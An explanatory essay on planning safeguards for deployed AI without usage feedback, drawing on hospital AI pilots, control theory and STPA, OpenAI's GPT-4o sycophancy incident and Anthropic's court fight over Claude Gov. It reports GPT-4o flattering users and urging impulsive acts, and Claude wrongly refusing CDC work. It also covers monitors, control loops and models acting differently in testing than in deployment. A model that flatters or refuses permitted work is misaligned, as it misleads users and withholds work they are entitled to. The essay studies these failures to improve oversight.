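# Safety planning for deployed AI without usage data or operator feedback

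## What does a safety plan need to learn from systems in use?

A safety plan for an AI system is a written account of the harms planners expect, the safeguards against them and the conditions for changing course. Companies that train AI models, governments and many organisations that use the models write such plans. Planners can settle part of the plan by testing the system before release, but they have to learn the rest afterwards from records of use, reports of accidents and near misses, and the people who run the system. A feedback loop is the path by which those results reach the planners and change the plan.

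Safety planners get little feedback from many deployed AI systems. Some models run on classified networks with no outside connection, some serve customers whose contracts forbid the provider to keep their data, and some can be downloaded by anyone. Planners still have to decide whether the safeguards work. It is easier to see what information is missing, and who might have it, by looking at one case.

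### A plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a language model (software that produces text in reply to text) to draft discharge notes, which tell the next doctor what happened during a patient's stay. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Raghu Subramanian and Rosner call these notes the main means of communication with family doctors, nursing facilities and, increasingly, patients themselves. A mistake in one can therefore affect a patient's care after they leave the hospital.

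In the hospital's plan, the expected use might be that junior doctors ask for a draft, correct it and sign it. The expected failures would be drafts that leave out a diagnosis, get a dose wrong or invent a finding. As safeguards, a doctor would read every draft before it goes out, and the software would show which records it drew on. The trigger for change would be more than two serious errors in a hundred letters. If reviewers found that many, the hospital would switch the tool off until someone found the cause.

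The hospital can check some of this beforehand. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether a model's summaries matched physicians' in quality and safety, using 100 randomly selected past hospital stays of three to six days. A test like that gives a fair idea of how often a model errs on short stays, but not of how often it errs on a six-week stay or what a tired doctor does with the draft at the end of a shift.

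Without usage data, a safety plan has to guess how people will use a system, and the guess is sometimes wrong. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) followed 25 staff at a Dutch academic hospital for nine weeks, while the model drafted 379 summaries. Staff copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers found recognisable model text in only 29.1% of the final letters. Staff may have rewritten or deleted what they copied, but the two percentages alone are not enough to tell. Either way, a planner who assumed that drafts become final letters would have misjudged what the safeguards were protecting.

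In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe a chat assistant that they built into the patient record system of a Brussels hospital. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians used it, and they asked for possible diagnoses in a quarter of conversations. After the whole hospital got access, note writing made up 20.7% of conversations and clinical decision support 11%. In most of the rest, users looked up facts or summarised records. None of this was misuse, since the team had meant the assistant to be general, but a safety plan that covered only note writing would have covered about a fifth of conversations.

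Use in the field also changed the list of failures. Physicians in the pilot reported four omissions in summaries, and only one report came with an explanation. In that case, the hospital's software had not indexed the pathology results properly, so the model never received them. The developer could have tested the model for a year without finding this fault, because it lay in the connection between the model and the hospital's records.

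The trigger is the weakest part of the plan. Somebody picked the threshold of two in a hundred, and it has no effect until somebody reads letters and counts. Counting doctors' corrections would be easier, but not every correction fixes a model error. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, had access to 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial product that drafts notes from consultation audio. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change unsupported by the model's input. Those changes may still be correct, because the clinician may have seen a late laboratory result or remembered an unrecorded conversation. A hospital that counted every edit as a model error would end up switching off a tool for omitting information it was never given.

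### Who can see what

Four roles matter for tracing where such evidence ends up. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the host is the organisation whose computers run it. The operator, which EU law calls the "deployer", uses the model in its own service or activity, as the hospital does. The user is the person who interacts with the model directly. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds application providers, the firms that build products on someone else's model, and affected people, here the patients.

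One organisation can fill several roles. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that OpenAI is developer, host and application provider for its chatbot ChatGPT. The Brussels hospital is both host and operator. It runs Qwen3-235B on its own server without internet access. The model has open weights, which means its developer has published its parameters for anyone to download, run and alter.

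How much a developer can see depends mostly on who hosts the system. Usage telemetry, the data a system sends back automatically, may range from nothing, to a daily count, to full records of prompts and answers.

| Setting | Host | What the developer can see | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Prompts, answers and account details, for as long as its own rules let it keep them | Users see their own conversations |
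| Customer with zero data retention | Usually the developer | Billing totals and automatic alerts, but no stored prompts or answers | The operator sees whatever it logs itself |
| Resale through another company's cloud | The cloud company | What the cloud company passes on | The cloud company may keep prompts and answers; the operator has its own logs |
| Air-gapped network | The operator or its contractor | What someone with clearance agrees to bring out | The operator sees whatever it logs |
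| Personal device | The user | What the software sends back, if the user allows it | Often only the user sees anything |
| Open weights | Anyone | Download counts and public reports | Each host sees its own traffic |

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automatic systems still examine each interaction as it passes, but the checks in use at the time examined each one separately. OpenAI's staff could not read the content even after an alert. OpenAI makes an exception for images that the system flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

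Resale puts another company between a developer and its customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. When Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 launched there in June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* listed three settings. AWS could store nothing, it might keep data without sharing them with the developer, or it could share them with the developer, which Fable 5 required. Within half a year, AWS had changed these rules. Under its revised documentation, AWS may keep data and, for some models, have its own staff review them, but it does not support sharing content with the developer. A developer that sells this way can therefore learn about misuse only from Amazon, and a planner has to check the retention rules again before relying on them.

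An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so evidence of how a model is used there stays inside. The usual example is the classified systems for which Anthropic offers Claude Gov, its models for US national security agencies. With open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, the evidence is spread across the operators who run them. Stein and colleagues note that if operators run an open model on rented servers, a cloud company still processes the traffic and could in principle report on it. When people run the model on their own hardware, there are many small hosts, and collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult.

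### What there is to know

Stein and colleagues sort the information that arises after release into three groups, which Stein and Dunlop phrase as questions about who uses AI, how they use it, and which harms follow. The first group, model integration and use, covers which firms and sectors build on a model, where, and at what volume. Hosts usually have this information. The second, application usage, covers what people ask for, which tools the system calls, and how often safeguards are triggered. The firm that built the application usually has this information. The third, incidents and impacts, covers harmful events, near misses, and slower effects on society, and comes mainly from observing the world.

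In the hospital's case, the host can count requests from one account, but only the hospital's own software shows that the requests were for discharge letters. If a letter doubles someone's dose of a blood thinner, the evidence turns up weeks later at a family doctor's practice, and nothing in the letter shows that a model wrote the line. Stein and colleagues therefore argue for linking the three groups, so that someone can trace a harm to the use that caused it and then to the safeguard that should change.

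They acknowledge the drawbacks. Figures by sector can show competitors gaps in the market. People who agree to share their chats know they are sharing them, which skews the sample. Requiring a company to publish misuse figures gives it a reason to detect less misuse.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a wider survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, as AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium. The reading list grew to 87 papers, none released after June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme.

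This work produced six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and rules, and the sixth category covers large-scale impacts on people. For the hospital, a host can handle operational monitoring from its own machines. Human factors monitoring requires someone near the ward who can tell whether doctors still read drafts carefully in the sixth month. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect.

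Their pages on visibility and transparency deal most directly with missing feedback. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless an operator monitors the use and passes the information on. Operators have no central body to report to. Workshop participants did not know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and "AI incident" has no settled definition. Logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and companies have made privacy promises to their business customers. Developers, hosts and application providers therefore each have only some of the information. Employers also cannot see how their employees use AI services through personal accounts.

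The list is credible, but Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often each obstacle stops a report. Their agreement with Stein and colleagues is also weaker support than it seems, because both papers by Stein and co-authors were among the five from which the literature search started, and Stein reviewed a draft. The workshops provide separate evidence for the findings. One participant asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, and Rao and colleagues record the question without an answer.

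### Missing, elsewhere or unread

A planner may have no information about a system in use because nobody recorded any, because someone else has the record, or because no one has looked at the existing record. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and it is easy to choose the wrong one.

Data that nobody collected cannot be recovered later. If a Bedrock customer chooses the setting for zero retention, AWS writes neither prompts nor answers to durable storage, so no later agreement or court order can recover them. Similarly, if no doctor connected a patient's relapse with a missing line in a letter, there is no record of that connection to recover. The planner can only collect new data, for instance by following up a sample of discharged patients from now on.

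When someone else holds the data, getting access is a matter of negotiation or law. Companies that sell drafting tools to clinics routinely collect the edits that clinicians make, but Jeong and colleagues note that no real edits from such products are public, so they had to build a partly synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions for others to study. Some arrangements deliberately limit the developer's access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data for detecting misuse in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

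Some records go unread even when the deployer has access to them, as at the Brussels hospital. During the pilot, physicians rated 47 of the 815 answers they could rate, or 5.8%. They left no feedback on the 73 conversations in which they drafted notes. In routine use from May to October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations and gave 190 ratings, fewer than one for every hundred answers. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot volunteers were unusually keen. To protect patients, the team deliberately classified pilot conversations by their title and first message, without reading the model's answers. They now suggest drawing random samples of conversations or having a second model flag answers that look unsafe.

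The hospital needed staff time, or software to do part of the reading, rather than more access. Customers of Anthropic's new system will need the same. When the system's automatic checks flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, so the customer has to find people to work through the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams.

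## Why does a plan go wrong when no feedback arrives?

A planner that receives no feedback, for whatever reason, keeps acting on what was true when the plan came out. Control engineers call this running open-loop, and they can explain its consequences well.

### Heaters and thermostats

An electric heater on a timer is an example of open-loop control. Somebody works out in October that a bedroom needs two hours of heat each evening, and sets the timer. The heater still runs for two hours when the room is cold in January or stuffy in a mild week, because nothing measures the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the target, switching the heater on or off, and measuring again.

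A heater on a timer works well as long as the weather doesn't change, but a thermostat can adjust to a cold January without a forecast because it responds to the room's temperature. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook by Åström and Murray, lists among the main attractions of feedback that the correction still works when the system has changed.

A safety plan has similar parts. The planner sets a limit on harm, a safeguard acts as the heater, the deployed AI system is the room, and reports from the field are the thermometer. In the hospital's plan, the doctor who reads each draft is the heater, and the count of serious errors is the thermometer. Without that count, the hospital can't adjust the doctor's review to the number of serious errors, just as a heater on a timer can't adjust to the room's temperature.

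FBSwiki warns that a badly designed feedback loop can make a system unstable, and that errors in the sensor feed into whatever the sensor controls. Suppose the hospital checks 50 letters a month against its limit of two serious errors in a hundred. Even if the true rate is 1%, about one month in eleven will turn up two or more letters with serious errors by chance, and the hospital would then switch off a tool that was working as planned.

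*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) treats AI governance as a hierarchy of feedback loops, in which each controller acts on signals from the level below. A regulator watches companies, a company's managers watch its engineers, and the engineers watch the system. If feedback stops at a low level, everyone above it can be left working from old information.

### Leveson's account of accidents

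That hierarchy comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* presents a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson argues that in many modern accidents every part worked as its designers intended, and the danger came from how the parts interacted. This is her objection to older methods, which look for the part that broke. She therefore defines safety as a set of limits on what the whole system may do, and an accident as a failure to enforce them.

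To enforce a limit, a controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe the process and a model of it. "Model" here means the controller's picture of the process, whether or not any AI is involved. A thermostat's model may hold only the current temperature, the target and a rule or two, while an air traffic controller's is vastly larger. Feedback keeps the model up to date, and accidents happen when the model no longer matches the process. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after its captain left the mooring with the car deck doors open, believing they were shut.

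Wrong feedback can do as much damage as none. Leveson cites a basic principle of system theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators' panel showed that a valve had moved as commanded when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve.

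*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes an accident with uncomfortable similarities to the release of an AI model. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst pellets did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor. The composition of the pellets changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test. Designers and operators believed a runaway reaction was impossible. When one began, the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

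The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Leveson could not tell from the accident report whether the Moerdijk designers never saw this evidence or thought it did not apply to them.

### How control fails

Leveson distinguishes four kinds of inadequate control action, and the hospital's rule for switching off its drafting tool could fail in each of these ways. The hospital may leave the tool on after errors pass the limit, or switch it off when it is working properly. It may wait until March to act on errors from November. Or it may end the control too soon by turning the tool back on before anyone has found the cause of the errors.

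Leveson explains why this happens by examining each part of the control loop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) does the same for systems that contain AI.

A controller may get poor instructions from the level above. Barrett and colleagues point out that if AI develops faster than regulation, a company may have no official limit to enforce, or one too vague to turn into a working rule.

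The controller's procedure may also be flawed, or may become flawed over time. For example, a regulator might relax its rules after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may have been luck. Planners who receive no incident reports are especially prone to this mistake, because they can't tell whether the system is safe or the reporting channel is broken.

A plan can also go wrong because the controller's picture of the process is inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI system whose surroundings shift away from its training conditions without the monitoring detecting it, so the operator keeps following safety procedures that no longer fit. The picture can even be wrong from the first day, for instance if a model behaves differently in testing than in deployment.

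Sometimes the planner gives the right instruction but it isn't carried out. A developer might publish a corrected version of an open-weight model while operators keep running the copy they downloaded. When several controllers share a process, each may leave the work to another. Leveson mentions a steel plant where a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. Similarly, a cloud company and the developer whose model it resells could each assume that the other is looking for misuse.

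### Hazard analysis for AI companies

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this theory into a procedure. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, with orders going down and feedback coming up. For each order, they ask whether it could be missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time, and then look for the causes.

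Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI company's internal research agent and found causes of harm, including missing feedback, that less structured methods may miss. The four questions also work on small systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied them to a software tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and found a model call that is never logged and a report that is emailed with validation errors unresolved.

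*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt at this so far. It studies a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software, and reconstructs the developer's controls from companies' published safety frameworks, risk reports and the law. The developer is also the host and operator, so the conditions for feedback are close to the best possible.

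Even so, 5 of the 21 control loops that Carlucci and colleagues drew had no feedback channel in the public record. These five covered maintaining the rules on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, deciding to scale up, permitting internal use before a full audit, and pausing or restricting the model. The gaps were mostly at the top, where people write and revise the plan. The record was much fuller on day-to-day enforcement, such as access controls and code review. They also found a named official who could widen a model's deployment early, but none who could narrow it.

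Late feedback was another problem. A safety team may correctly decide to shut down an agent but act too late because the warning sat in a queue or the decision needed approval.

A related method, which looks at ordinary work instead of faulty orders, suggested how safeguards might weaken with nobody at fault. Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each step is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so their effects add up. Safeguards can also weaken suddenly when a new model arrives and the monitors still have settings that suited the old one.

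So far, STPA is a good way to find out which questions an AI safety plan leaves open, but it does not measure how dangerous the gaps are. Carlucci and colleagues say that a loop missing from public documents may exist inside a company, that other analysts would draw the structure differently, and that they have not confirmed any of the hazards in practice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems. Evidence from ordinary software is somewhat encouraging. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

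### How fast the error grows

To see how much error missing feedback can cause, suppose a developer's plan assumes that 2% of conversations with its model are medical, which is correct on the day of release. The true share then doubles every quarter. The table shows the planners' error in percentage points under three arrangements.

| End of quarter | True share | No review | Yearly review, current figures | Yearly review, figures a quarter old |
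|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 16% | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 32% | 30 | 30, then 0 after the review | 30, then 16 after the review |
| 5 | 64% | 62 | 32 | 48 |

The doubling has to stop there, since a share cannot exceed 100%. A yearly review removes the whole error at the end of the first year, but one quarter later the planners are off by 32 points, more than they were before the review.

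While the share doubles every quarter, if reviews come every *k* quarters and use figures that are *d* quarters old, the true share just before the next review is 2^(*k*+*d*) times what the plan assumes. With current figures, yearly reviews allow a sixteenfold error and quarterly reviews a twofold one. Each quarter of delay in the data increases the error as much as an extra quarter between reviews.

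The error matters because developers size safeguards for the usage they expect. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a quarter, and the developer pays staff to read 200 of the 2,000 medical conversations it expects, or one in ten. After a year there are 32,000 medical conversations a quarter, and the same staff read one in 160. The review is now a sixteenth as thorough as planned, even though nobody has cut it back.

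The yearly columns also assume that the reviewers have usage figures when they meet. Without those figures, they have no reason to change the 2%, and their error is the same as in the "no review" column however often they meet.

The way people use a deployed AI changes over time. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. It wrote this after an episode in which it went wrong despite having plenty of feedback.

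### When the feedback is the fault

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to overweighting short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

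According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports testing it with a training run that left out the ratings.

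Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing the new version, given to a small number of users, with the old one. The users seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just taught the model to earn that kind of approval, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were good for people. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the numbers looked good.

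The ratings were plentiful and prompt, but they only showed that users approved. OpenAI took them as evidence that the model was behaving well, which is the same kind of mistake as in the valve indicator example.

Feedback from wide use also exposed the fault within days, after ratings in a small test had hidden it. Users soon noticed the flattery, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) recounts. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday, three days after the rollout began, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

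OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Both would give it another way to detect problems. Its earlier plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction seems a weaker remedy, since someone who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied for a long time.

### Feedback that can correct a plan

First, the signal must measure what the plan limits, which for the hospital is serious errors in letters, not edits or ratings. At least part of the signal should also come from a measure that the model has not been trained to raise.

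How fast feedback must arrive depends on how fast use changes and how much margin the safeguards have. In the worked example, if a developer's safeguards could handle four times the expected medical use, the time between reviews and the age of the figures could total up to six months. The developer could review every six months with current figures, or every three months with figures three months old.

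Feedback must also reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI could change GPT-4o overnight because it ran the model on its own service. A developer whose model runs on a hospital's server might hear of the same fault just as quickly but be unable to switch the model off.

None of this requires full records of use, provided the planners have written down their assumptions. Leveson recommends deriving warning signs from those assumptions, which are similar to the signposts that some planners choose in advance. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted a new test. Her book gives another example, in which the designers of heart pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began to use the pacemakers in children. If the manufacturer had recorded that assumption, it could treat an order from a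 children's hospital as a warning, without seeing any patient data.

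## What happens when a developer cannot see its model on a classified network?

Anthropic provides Claude Gov, its model for national security agencies, under terms that assume nobody will use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fight without human control. Anthropic cannot see whether that assumption holds. Asking the customer has also been harder for Anthropic than it would be for a pacemaker manufacturer, which can telephone a children's hospital about an order. When one of Anthropic's executives asked about a military operation, the Pentagon counted the question against the company.

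The details are public because the two sides went to court. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In March 2026, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive work. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. To answer the charge that it might sabotage Claude, it had to explain how little access it had to the model on classified networks.

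### The facts that nobody disputed

The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Anthropic is the developer, the Pentagon is the operator, and others own the computers.

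Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave as people intend, automatic safeguards look for harmful activity and sometimes step in, and customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the only automatic safeguard is a monitor that records a risk score for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect what the model does.

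Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its usage policy. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and it permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Lin calls the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. The company also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

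Lin does not say who, if anyone, looks at the risk scores. If nobody does, giving Anthropic access would solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to read the scores.

Correcting a fault would be slow even if Anthropic heard of one. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people produce. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon decides whether and when to install the new model.

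Most of this comes from declarations by Anthropic's own executives. The other party ran the systems and had a strong motive to contradict the company but didn't, so the declarations call for less caution than a company's account of itself normally would. Better public evidence about a classified deployment would be hard to find.

### What came back

Outside the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic heard only praise from government customers about Claude's performance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Like ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, this praise showed that the model was useful but gave little evidence about the two limits. An analyst who got good results using Claude to sift through Americans' private records would have praised it too.

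In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic also learned of these refusals, and then worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even careless, or that it was dissatisfied after the fix.

This feedback loop worked because the people who met the fault wanted it fixed. Wrongful refusals tend to come to light this way, when someone who needs an answer doesn't get it and complains. When a model helps with something the policy forbids, the user has what they wanted and no reason to report it.

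Suppose that in one month a model wrongly refuses 100 requests and wrongly grants another 100. Users report 20 of the wrongful refusals but only one of the wrongly granted requests. A developer who relied only on those reports would loosen the safeguards, even though the two errors are equally common. The developer would probably loosen them again the next month.

### The price of a question

Anthropic could not see the scores or prompts, but it could still ask about Claude's use. At some point, an Anthropic executive commented on Claude's use in a particular operation to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, later said the executive had questioned whether that use was proper. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use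 was wrong or illegal, or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

If the executive was asking whether Claude could do the job, the question was the ordinary follow-up that any safety plan needs. Michael took it differently. On March 2 he wrote a four-page memo explaining how a manageable negotiation had become a threat to national security. It was the only analysis behind the designation that Lin considered. Michael wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations and grown hostile in the press. He also wrote that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during military operations. The department's lawyers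 later cited this questioning in court as a reason to fear sabotage.

The complaint about approving operations also concerns feedback. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic would have learned from those calls about the uses that worried it. But a commander would have had to call a company before going ahead with an operation that needed an exception, which the Pentagon understandably would not accept. Reporting such uses to Anthropic afterward would have served the safety plan nearly as well.

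Nobody can say how much the question about the operation cost Anthropic by itself. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism of the department had caused the measures, while the appeals court in Washington attributed them to the company's refusal of a contract term. Neither treated the question as the main cause.

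Every other supplier can now read in a public court file that the Pentagon listed a question among its reasons for distrust. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin's court that the government's actions could discourage open discussion among the people who best understand the technology. Their warning is a prediction, they have an interest in the outcome, and it would be hard to measure discussion that never took place. But a supplier with a large defence contract has an obvious reason not to ask its next question. The parties could reduce that risk by naming in the contract an official who takes such questions, and by agreeing that asking one does not count as an objection.

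### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the law. The statute in her case concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read that as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued about its contract openly. She did not think that asking probing questions made a supplier a potential adversary.

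Lin concluded that the department's original fear about access after deployment had no basis. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and he said much the same in a declaration on March 17. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The department's lawyers then told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

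The remaining worry was that Anthropic might supply a new model with something hidden in it. Lin answered that the department tests each model before approving it and controls when a new one is installed. The department had offered no evidence that its tests would miss tampering. She also pointed out that many other technology vendors could hide something in an update.

On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, recounts that the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

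The statute's wording helped the government because it covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this requires no malice. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," a passage Anthropic later quoted in a petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Both the feedback Anthropic had received and the question it had asked counted against it in the ruling. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the majority cited restrictions in Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, apparently the episode Michael had complained about. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which is critical of the ruling,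 objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, concluded from these episodes that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations.

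Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk, she thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

Lin wrote that Anthropic cannot enforce its limits technically, and Katsas wrote that it can, through training. Both can be right, because Lin was describing a model already in use and Katsas was describing how the company makes the next one. Training can teach a model to refuse a kind of request before anyone has made it. It works much less well when a request is permitted or forbidden because of facts outside the prompt, such as whose records a file contains or whether an officer will approve a strike.

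Anthropic doesn't find out whether its training was too strong or too weak, so the training is open-loop control. Katsas's worry therefore has some merit even if Anthropic's intentions are good, since a model whose safeguards nobody can adjust to actual use will sometimes refuse at the wrong moment. The Pentagon's tests should catch some of those refusals, but only in situations that the testers think of. Removing Anthropic would not solve the problem, because other developers also train their models to refuse. Telling the developer more about refusals in the field would reduce it.

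Both disputes continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, but Lin's ruling against the broader measures stands.

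### OpenAI's own monitor

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI has the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work.

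Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and can update its own safety classifiers, which are programs that score prompts or answers for signs of harmful use. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI says this setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

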